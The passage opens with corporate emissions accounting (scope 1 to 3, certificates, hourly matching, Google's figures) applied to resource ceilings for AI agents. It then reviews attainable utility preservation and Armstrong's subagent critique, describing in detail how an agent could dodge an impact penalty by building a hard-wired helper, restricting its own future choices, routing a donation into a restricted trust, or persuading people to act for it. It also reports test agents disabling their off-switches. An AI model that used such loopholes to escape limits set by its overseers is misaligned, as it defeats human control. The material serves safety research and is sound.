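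Suppose a government limits the three firms to 350 tonnes between them. If it counts only scope 1, the data centre can cut its own emissions to zero by shutting off its generators and renting computing from a firm outside the group, but someone else then burns the diesel. If the government counts all scopes, the three firms' reports add up to 1,050 tonnes, three times the limit. Raising the limit to 1,050 doesn't help, because the sum depends on how many companies are in the chain. If the chip maker bought the mine, the merged firm and the data centre would each report 350 tonnes, and the sum would fall to 700 with no change in emissions.

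The same trade-off applies to any resource. If only one firm counts each tonne or kilowatt-hour, the totals add up but leave out what a firm causes others to use. If firms also count what they cause others to use, several may count the same tonne, and their totals can't be added together to check a shared ceiling. Budget conservation among AI agents depends on totals that add up, so it also leaves out what an agent causes others to use.

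One way to avoid this is to charge only the final buyer. The data centre's scope 1 and upstream scope 3 emissions total 350 tonnes, which counts the whole chain once. This works as long as no buyer on the list supplies another.

Double counting does little harm when nobody adds companies' totals together. Scope 3 is mainly meant to show a company where it could cut emissions the most. Quantis, a sustainability consultancy, points out that if a supplier cuts its emissions, both the processor and the retailer can report a reduction, and it sees this overlap as a reason for them to cooperate.

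### Splitting each tonne into shares

Economists have also worked out ways to divide responsibility so that the shares add up to the total. In 2007 Manfred Lenzen and colleagues proposed that each firm keep a fraction of the emissions that reach it and pass the rest to its customers. The fraction it keeps is its value added (sales minus purchases) divided by its sales.

Suppose the mine spends $40 million on supplies and sells its metal for $100 million. Its value added is 60% of its sales, so it keeps 60 of its 100 tonnes and passes on 40. The chip maker adds those 40 tonnes to its own 200, for a total of 240. If it buys $200 million of inputs and sells $400 million of chips, it keeps half and passes on 120. The data centre adds its own 50, for a total of 170. The data centre is then responsible for much of its suppliers' emissions, but a shared ceiling would still work because the three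 shares (60, 120 and 170) add up to the 350 tonnes emitted.

Dividing the emissions among firms requires a judgement about who deserves what. A simpler rule might let every seller keep half, giving shares of 50, 125 and 175, but that rule is easy to manipulate. If the chip maker split into a factory and a design firm, the tonnes would pass through an extra company and the data centre's share would drop from 175 to 112.5. Dividing by value added avoids this, because the two new firms together would keep exactly what the old one kept. However, a firm that raises its prices then takes on a larger share without polluting any more. Every firm must also reveal its margins to whoever does the calculation, which few would do willingly.

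### How certificates change the figure

Companies calculate scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions per megawatt-hour on its local grid. The market-based method bases emissions on the company's contracts, including those for certificates. A wind farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, separately from the electricity, and under this method the buyer counts that megawatt-hour as emission-free.

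Suppose two customers on a grid each use 50 MWh. Half the power comes from wind and half from gas, which emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, so the grid emits 20 tonnes. The location-based method gives each customer 10 tonnes. If the first customer buys all the wind certificates, its market-based figure is zero. The second should then report 20 tonnes, since only gas power is left. If it uses the grid average instead, it reports 10, and the other 10 tonnes go unreported. To prevent this, accountants need a "residual mix", an average that leaves out power somebody has already claimed. Ernst & Young notes that comprehensive residual mix figures exist only in Europe, so elsewhere more than one customer may count the same clean power.

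Google shows how far the two methods can diverge. Its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) covers 2025, and Ernst & Young's review gives both results by region:

| Region | Electricity used | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.2 TWh | 11.67 million tonnes | 0.78 million tonnes |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6.3 TWh | 1.10 million | 0.13 million |
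| Latin America | 0.6 TWh | 0.13 million | 0.01 million |
| Asia Pacific | 4.5 TWh | 2.25 million | 1.88 million |
| Total | 43.6 TWh | 15.15 million | 2.82 million |

The location-based total is more than five times the market-based one. A ceiling of 5 million tonnes would be exceeded threefold under the location-based method but comfortably met under the market-based one. The 2% cut in Google's operational emissions announced in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) was calculated using the market-based method.

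Google also states that it matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable sources. It counts renewable power already in local grids, which supplies about a quarter of the total, and buys extra where renewable power is plentiful to make up for places where it is scarce. In Asia Pacific, renewable power covers only 15% of Google's electricity use.

### The argument over hourly matching

Under the GHG Protocol's current scope 2 rules, a company can match its electricity use with certificates over a whole year. A data centre in Ireland can cover its winter consumption with certificates from Spanish solar farms that ran in summer, as Kitco explains. The GHG Protocol began formally revising these rules in 2022. In October 2025 it opened a public consultation on a stricter version, which would require large companies to match their electricity use hour by hour with sources that could plausibly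 deliver power to them.

The share of its electricity that a data centre matches with clean power can be much lower when counted hour by hour than over a whole day. Suppose a data centre uses 1 MWh every hour and buys 24 MWh a day from a solar farm that runs for eight hours. Its purchases match all its use over the day, but only 8 MWh, or a third, hour by hour. The grid's other power stations supply the remaining 16 MWh.

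Google and Microsoft lead the companies that want more detailed accounting. Killian Daly, who runs EnergyTag, a non-profit that promotes round-the-clock clean power, argues that the old rules made sense when renewables were rare, but the problem now is the hours when grids rely on gas. Amazon, Meta and Salesforce belong to a group that would instead reward companies for building clean power on the dirtiest grids, wherever those companies use electricity. A solar farm in a coal-dependent country may well prevent more emissions than one beside an Irish data centre. Sam Kimmins of the Climate Group, a non-profit, doubts that companies would build on the dirtiest grids, because he expects them to choose the cheapest places.

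The other objection to hourly matching is its cost. Lee Taylor, whose company runs a clean power marketplace, calls it a "massive threat" to voluntary purchases. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a research group, concedes that matching every hour is unrealistically expensive, but says that reaching 80–90% costs little more than annual matching. The Irish Times' *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (2024) reported that Amazon, Meta and Google, which have a commercial interest in the rules, had funded and lobbied the GHG Protocol and financed research that supported their positions.

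The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, and support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), many respondents argued that market-based figures describe what a company buys and so need no physical link to what it uses. Others wanted claims to match real growth in clean power on the grid. Most groups of respondents agreed on exempting smaller firms and protecting existing contracts.

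The GHG Protocol has since moved towards letting both sides have a figure. In an informal poll at a July 2026 meeting of its standards board, a large majority favoured developing two separate market-based measures, each supporting different claims, but the board has made no final decision, according to the summary of the GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) meeting. The GHG Protocol is also merging its standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication at the end of 2028, according to a GHG Protocol (2026) Q&A. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, may move sooner, since an SBTi (2026) working group has discussed hourly matching for large electricity users.

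In the meantime, the GHG Protocol advises companies that adopt its new approach early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another. Separate reporting matters for a company like Google, which estimates that its efforts avoided 58 million tonnes in 2025, compared with a scenario in which it took no action. That is about three times the 18.8 million tonnes it reported for all three scopes using market-based scope 2. If Google could subtract the avoided tonnes, its reported emissions would be far below zero, based on a scenario nobody can observe.

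For a resource ceiling, the location-based method is the better choice because a plan can't lower the figure by buying renewable energy certificates. However, a yearly grid average doesn't show whether a data centre ran on a windy night or a still evening.

### How much of scope 3 anyone has measured

Alphabet discloses what share of the emissions in most scope 3 categories it calculated with data from suppliers and other partners.

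| Category | Emissions in 2025 | Share from partners' data |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and buildings, plus use of products sold | 8.98 million tonnes | About 7% |
| Purchased goods and services | 4.02 million | About 2% |
| Incoming transport | 1.07 million | Nearly 100% |
| Leased assets | 0.56 million | About 69% |
| Business travel | 0.45 million | About 6% |

Fuel supply, waste and commuting account for the other 0.87 million tonnes, and Alphabet does not report what share of these emissions is based on partners' data. If that share is counted as zero, only about 14% of the scope 3 total is based on partners' data.

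That figure is a rough guide to quality. Data from partners may also be estimates, as when a haulier works out emissions from weight and distance. The other 86% includes estimates from Alphabet's own models of its servers, which use some details of suppliers' manufacturing. For many purchases, though, Alphabet multiplies the money it spent by average emissions per dollar for the relevant American industry. Two suppliers that charge the same price are then assigned the same emissions, even if one runs on coal and the other on hydropower.

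In its review, Ernst & Young mostly made inquiries and compared figures, and it concluded that it was not aware of any material changes the numbers needed. It says such a review gives substantially less assurance than a full examination, and that different acceptable methods can produce materially different results.

Certificates also affect scope 3 figures. The NewClimate Institute's *Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains* reports that several large technology companies use market-based figures for scope 3, although current guidance requires location-based ones. Alphabet uses its suppliers' market-based figures where it can get them. Google also leaves some purchases it considers peripheral, including some food, out of the total it counts towards its climate goals, according to ESG Dive.

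Independent recalculation suggests that gaps like these are large. In 2021 Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll adjusted the reports of 56 technology companies for inconsistent figures, partly covered categories and missing activities, and concluded that the reports omitted half of the companies' total emissions. Their additions were also estimates, so the true gap could be quite different, and reporting has improved since. But the errors they found made reported emissions too low, as one would expect when companies choose what to include.

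### Applying the method to a plan

A reviewer can reuse the scope 1 and 2 part with little extra work. A meter and a fuel bill give the energy used on site, and if the ceiling is in tonnes, the grid's average emissions rate converts the electricity into emissions. If the ceiling is in kilowatt-hours, renewable energy certificates don't matter, because buying one doesn't change the meter reading.

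Upstream use is harder to find out. The clinic would have to ask the manufacturer how much energy went into its pump, and the manufacturer, like the companies that sell synthetic training data, may not know or may not want to answer. Estimating from price is easier but works badly when a plan receives discounts or donations. At an assumed 0.4 kWh per dollar, a $25,000 pump counts as 10,000 kWh. The same pump counts as 8,000 kWh with a $5,000 discount and as zero if it is donated, unless the reviewer uses its market price. Carbon figures can't replace energy figures either, because aluminium made with hydropower has low emissions but still takes a lot of electricity.

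A rough estimate may still be enough. Suppose the 12,000 kWh of factory energy could be wrong by half in either direction. Including the site's 500 kWh, the plan then used between 6,500 and 18,500 kWh. The reviewer can be sure that it exceeded a ceiling of 2,000 kWh, but can't tell whether it exceeded one of 15,000 kWh. It makes sense to ask suppliers for data only on the few largest items, use averages for the rest, and have the plan state how much of its total is estimated. ClimatePartner's *What is the GHG Protocol Scope 3 Standard?* reports that draft rules would require companies to disclose something similar.

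The reviewer can avoid double counting by treating the whole plan as one company. If one sub-agent has a bracket made and another installs it, the bracket's energy counts once, when its materials enter the plan from outside. Totals from separate plans can be added together under a shared ceiling as long as no plan supplies another.

The downstream category for energy that products use after sale is also worth copying. Manufacturers count this energy, but a ceiling on installing a pump leaves it out. If a cheap pump takes 2,000 kWh less to make than a more expensive one but uses 1,000 kWh more each year, it looks better when the manager approves the plan, but its total energy use is higher after the first two years.

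## A toy robot whose limit does not cover the helper it builds

Energy and money accounts cover what a plan uses or causes others to use, but a reviewer who worries about what an AI system could do next needs a limit on its reach. In the pump example, the figure for reach left out everyone the system had not yet written to. One way to avoid this omission is to measure reach by the goals a system could achieve, without listing its resources. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed such a method, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) then showed that a robot under such a limit can build a second robot that the limit barely affects.

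### A penalty on what an agent could do

Turner and his colleagues note that designers often reward an AI system for slightly the wrong thing. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because nobody told it not to, correcting its instructions afterwards won't repair the machine. Breaking the machine also makes it harder to achieve almost any goal the machine is useful for. A penalty for changing the robot's ability to achieve a variety of side goals should therefore discourage such damage, even if the designers never thought of it.

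The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_Rᵢ(s, a) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)

- s is the agent's current situation, a is the action it is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing.
- R is the reward for the task, and R_AUP is the reward after the penalty.
- R₁, R₂ and so on are the side goals, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
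- Q_Rᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on side goal Rᵢ if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Later rewards count for less, because each turn of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.
- λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

Suppose the clinic's agent has two side goals, digging a well and repairing a roof, and could score 10 on each if it did nothing this turn. Opening a $200,000 credit line would raise those scores to 16 and 14. The penalty is 6 + 4 = 10 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 1 the agent loses 10/20 = 0.5 points of reward, even though it hasn't spent any of the money. Buying a small part might lower both scores to 9.8, in which case the agent would lose only 0.02 points.

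When Turner first presented the idea, he claimed that it seemed to go a long way towards removing an AI's drives to acquire resources, improve itself and protect itself. Resources help with most goals, so acquiring them changes most of the scores. Designers don't have to define "resource" or put a price on anything, and a loan, a favour and a new tool all count if they make the agent more capable. This is an advantage over a ledger, which records only the kinds of resource its designers thought of.

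The penalty counts gains as well as losses partly to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can achieve nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch would greatly increase its scores. A penalty for losses alone would not count that increase.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The AUP agent did none of these things, even with as few as five random side goals, but it had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error still disabled the off-switch at ordinary settings of λ.

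Turner and colleagues speculated that a few relevant side goals would also work where an agent can't see everything, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that such measures remain limited to simple settings like grid worlds because they need an observable environment. However, Armstrong's objection would apply even to an agent that could calculate the penalty exactly.

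### Two buttons and a box of parts

In Armstrong's grid world, a robot earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. Just west of the button is a door that robots can pass through only eastwards. The robot can assemble three parts lying beside it into a second robot, the helper, which can move and act as the first robot does.

The penalty is based on one side goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The button stands for whatever the designers don't want the robot to become better at reaching. The robot starts eight moves away, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, its score on the side goal is γ⁸, or 0.43. From one square away, the score would be 0.9.

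The short route to the blue button goes right past the red one, so a robot that takes it becomes much better at pressing the red button and is penalized. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot will prefer a winding corridor that keeps it at least eight moves from the red button until it has passed through the door. This route takes 28 turns and earns a reward of γ²⁸, or about 0.05.

The helper can take the short route in nine turns. If the robot needs ten turns to build it, the helper reaches the blue button on turn 19, and the reward is γ¹⁹, or about 0.14. Building the helper earns more than the long walk if it takes fewer than 19 turns and neither building nor releasing the helper adds to the penalty. Whether they do depends on what the penalty compares the robot's situation with.

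### Comparing with one turn of doing nothing

The formula compares each action with doing nothing for that turn, which Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. The robot stays where it is while it assembles the helper. Its quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, just as if it had done nothing, so the penalty is zero at every step.

The robot programs the helper to do nothing for its first two turns and whatever the robot wants after that. The two idle turns keep the helper from speeding up or blocking the robot's own path to the red button, which would change the score. The robot then attaches the helper's legs, switches it on and does nothing for the rest of the episode. From then on, the formula compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does, even if it stands on the red button.

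Armstrong extends this to any number of side goals. Suppose the helper can see what the robot is trying to do, and takes itself apart if the robot ever starts pursuing a side goal. The score Q_R(s, build) assumes that the robot does pursue side goal R after building the helper. In that imagined future the helper is gone, so:

Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅)

This holds for each side goal, so the total penalty is zero. In reality the robot never pursues a side goal, and the helper stays.

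This proof treats building the helper as a single action. Armstrong concedes that his argument is most open to criticism when construction takes many steps, because a half-finished machine might temporarily make its builder more capable. He suggests writing the helper's program first and building the machine around it, so that the builder never owns a general-purpose robot. He shows that this works in the grid world, but for complicated machines he has only a general argument that a very intelligent agent would probably find a way to do this.

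Comparing one turn ahead also misses delayed effects, such as those of disabling an off-switch that would have shut the agent down two turns later. Turner and colleagues therefore had their planning agents imagine doing nothing for several turns after each action. This restricts the helper somewhat, because the robot really does nothing after building it. The imagined future matches the real one, so the helper can't behave well in one and badly in the other. The case is then much like a penalty that compares the present with a world where the robot never acted.

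### Comparing with never having acted

With this fixed inaction baseline, the comparison score in the grid world stays at γ⁸ however long the robot has been active. Armstrong first considers a penalty only for exceeding it:

penalty = max(0, V(s) − γ⁸)

V(s) is the best score the robot can get on the red button from situation s. Without a helper, V(s) is γ to the power of the robot's distance from the button.

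When the helper is one square from the red button, it could press the button on the next turn. But V(s) measures what the robot itself could do, and the robot is still eight moves away with no way to redirect the helper. The robot's score is still 0.43, so the penalty is zero.

The helper must not press the red button. If it were on its way there, the robot could collect the side reward just by waiting, and V(s) would rise towards 1 as the helper approached. So the robot programs the helper to do nothing until the robot is clearly not heading for the red button, and then to do anything that doesn't press it. The robot hard-wires this program before attaching the legs, since being able to reprogram the helper would add to the robot's own score.

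The helper is therefore under a weaker limit than the robot that built it, which may not become better at pressing the red button. The helper may do anything except press it. Armstrong changes the rule so that the red button gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. If the button blocks the short route, the helper can walk over it by pausing there for one extra turn. The robot can't do the same without a penalty, because V(s) assumes that it would take the reward.

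The limit can even make building a helper more attractive. If Armstrong removes the one-way door, the last part of the winding corridor also brings the robot within eight moves of the red button, so it incurs a penalty on that stretch. Building the helper and staying put has a penalty of zero, the lowest of any plan that presses the blue button.

### Obedient and independent helpers

The robot avoids the penalty only if it gives up control of the helper. Suppose the helper is one square north of the red button and would obey if the robot shouted "go south". The robot could then have the button pressed in one turn, so its score would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47. An obedient helper counts in full because its moves are in effect the robot's own. Similarly, accountants consolidate a company only if the sponsor controls it.

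A penalty for becoming less capable works the other way round. In another of Armstrong's examples, the helper has no legs, so the robot has to give up its own. If the robot was 15 moves from the red button, its score falls from γ¹⁵ to zero, and it is penalized for the difference. An obedient helper can prevent this penalty, because the robot could still send it to the button, but an independent helper can't.

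AUP penalises both gains and losses, so the robot needs a helper that obeys it just enough. If the red button is eight moves away, the helper has to stay within eight moves of it, ready to go there on command, but take exactly eight turns to arrive. Armstrong compares this to someone who has to keep little cash in their pocket, and who spends it but carries a bank card. He admits that meeting such conditions for many side goals at once would be difficult. But a helper with more intelligence and more possible actions would have more ways to do it, and it only has to bring the penalty below what the robot would otherwise incur.

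In the extreme case, the robot seals itself inside a much stronger machine. The machine is committed to obeying the robot only in certain circumstances that will never arise, and is otherwise unrestricted. That commitment keeps the robot's scores where they should be.

Armstrong concludes that the weakness doesn't depend on helpers. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future choices. If the robot could lock its joints so that it couldn't turn while walking, it could take the short route past the red button itself without raising its score, because it would be unable to turn towards the button.

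The clinic's agent could do something similar with money. Suppose a donor offers $200,000, and the agent asks the donor to put it in a trust that may spend it only on pumps. The agent can't use the money to dig a well or repair a roof, so its scores on those side goals stay the same and the penalty is close to zero, even though the whole sum serves its main task. A ledger of contributed use would count the $200,000 because the agent induced the gift.

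### Why not just count the helper's abilities?

An obvious repair is to add the helper's score to the robot's, but this requires the designers to say in advance what a helper is. Armstrong points out that the robot could do the job with something that makes no choices, such as a boulder that rolls through the short corridor onto the blue button. Scoring the boulder as it passes the red button would mean calculating how well it could press that button if it tried, which makes no sense. Yet the hard-wired helper is in much the same position, because its program prevents it from turning south just as momentum prevents the boulder.

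Counting everyone's abilities would avoid the need to define a sub-agent, but it would create a different problem. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and sub-agents. The reader considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, and concluded that the agent would then want to stop people from becoming too good at the side goals.

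Outside grid worlds, helpers can be hard to detect. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that an agent could call copies of itself through a paid service, or train or program another agent, and that methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent are lacking. Software sub-agents that receive a share of a budget are easy to detect because the system records the transfer.

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) call the sub-agent a symptom of a more general issue, since the agent could instead persuade a person to do what it wants. The agent would then build nothing that an inspector could find. The penalty would also count even less of what the person can do, because a volunteer who has promised nothing is more independent than a machine the agent programmed.

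*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) avoids defining agency by treating a sub-agent as a new physical process that the agent can start. In its example, a factory agent can build a second assembly line that stops on a signal from the main agent, or an equally expensive one that ignores the signal. The designer needs to know only whether the process will stop, so the same test covers things that are not agents, such as a rolling boulder. However, a process that can be stopped may still use a lot of resources before anyone stops it.

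Later work on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown, also treats helpers separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes modifying a system's goal so that it accepts updates, but the method needs an extension to cover any new agents the system creates. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five objectives, with obeying people first, a version of AUP fourth and the task itself last. He claims a bound on the probability of safety violations that also covers agents that create others. He also requires sub-agents to respect shutdown commands, which would rule out the robot's disobedient helper. But a helper that obeys every shutdown command could still collect resources until someone tells it to shut down.

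### Turner's answers

Turner accepted that an agent might trick the penalty with a machine that steps in whenever it pursues a side goal. In 2020 he proposed using the main task as the only side goal. An agent that seeks power does so to get better at its own task, he argued, so penalising it for becoming better at that task removes the motive. He also stopped penalising losses and immediate reward, and changed the scale. With V_R(s) as the most the agent could achieve on its task from situation s, s′ as the situation after acting and s″ as the situation after doing nothing, the new penalty was:

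λ × max(0, expected V_R(s′) − expected V_R(s″)) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

His main argument was an upper bound. The agent's reward after the penalty is its task reward minus something, so it can never exceed the task reward:

V_R(s) ≥ V_R_AUP(s)

If the agent were kept from becoming much better at its task, it would therefore also gain little under the penalised reward. A helper that held V_R(s) down to avoid the penalty would also hold back the agent's work on the task, so the agent would have no reason to build it.

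The inequality is correct, but it doesn't settle the case. Armstrong replied that the agent can erase the difference between acting and pausing without delaying the task for long. Suppose again that building the helper takes ten turns and its walk to the blue button takes nine. The robot programs the helper to restrain it for one turn before setting off if finished on time, and to set off at once if finished a turn late. Either way the helper presses the button on turn 20, so the robot does equally well whether it pauses for a turn or keeps building. The penalty is zero throughout the construction and stays at zero afterwards, when the robot does nothing.

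The upper bound doesn't prevent this because V_R(s) was high from the start. The best way to reach the blue button already involved building the helper, and the formula penalizes only gains over a one-turn pause. Turner basically agreed that the problem comes from an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. It had survived all his improvements, which he saw as some, though not strong, evidence that it was harder than the others. He still thought a better design might solve it.

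His other answer was to the reader who had asked who is responsible when two people's son breaks a vase. The reader thought a robust measure would need rules of accountability like the ones people use. Turner called responsibility a red herring, because impact is about how people's ability to get what they want changes, whoever causes the change. That definition is reasonable, and a measure of everyone's abilities would detect a dangerous helper whoever built it. But AUP uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for other people's, which is why it misses the helper. A resource ceiling still needs some rule of responsibility, since the clinic has to decide whose spending counts towards its $10,000.

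Turner later became more doubtful, writing at the end of his 2020 series on impact that he was not that excited about using such measures to restrain advanced AI. He thought developers under competitive pressure would be tempted to weaken or drop the penalty, and that limiting one agent might not stop many agents from gradually taking the world in a bad direction. He gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists, and a 65% chance that some version of AUP could prevent side effects when AI less capable than people does a very wide range of real tasks.

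Turner has since added a note to these posts saying that they treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception. He now thinks that reward during training shapes a system's behaviour, and that the system doesn't necessarily try to maximise it. This weakens both Armstrong's objection and Turner's proposal. Armstrong's robot builds a helper because it maximises the formula exactly, and a system that had only learned cautious habits might never look for the loophole. But a reviewer of such a system would have no guarantee that the formula limits anything.

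### Measures that held up better

Armstrong compared AUP with two earlier measures. Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach states of the world. "Twenty billion questions", from Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, penalises changes in a very long list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The table combines his results.

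| Measure | Does a helper defeat it when the comparison is one turn of doing nothing? | Does a helper defeat it when the comparison is never having acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| AUP | Yes | Mostly |

Twenty billion questions does well with the fixed baseline because it doesn't refer to the agent. If the Shanghai index moves, the penalty is the same whether the robot, the helper or a boulder moved it. Relative reachability refers to the agent, but it penalises only losses, which an independent helper can't offset. Naiff and Goel add that a helper can still make the agent more powerful, and that a powerful enough agent can do drastic things while keeping all its options open.

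The fixed baseline has a drawback too. In one test by Turner and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Agents with the fixed baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if they had never acted. An agent with the stepwise comparison, which an agent can get around by building a helper, didn't do this. Neither did an agent that compared everything with the starting state, but in other tests that agent disabled its off-switch and blocked a moving pallet it should have left alone.

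Other measures of an agent's influence may not help either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) considers empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions can determine what happens later, as a measure of its causal impact. But once an independent helper is running, the robot's own actions no longer affect what the helper does, so empowerment would probably miss it for the same reason AUP does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP by allowing any scoring function and adjusting λ while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Those guarantees depend on the scoring function, and one that scores only the agent's own options would miss the helper too.

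For the clinic, a short list of facts about the village may be more useful than a measure of the agent's abilities. The manager could record the equipment in the yard, the clinic's debts and the electricity used in the village, and investigate any large change, whoever seems to have made it. The manager would still have to judge what would have happened without the agent, as with the neighbour who might have lent a ladder anyway. The manager could also require approval for anything that will keep running after the agent stops, such as a program, a company or a standing order. This rule would cover both the boulder and the helper, and nobody would have to decide whether either is an agent. It would also cover the pump, which the manager has already approved.
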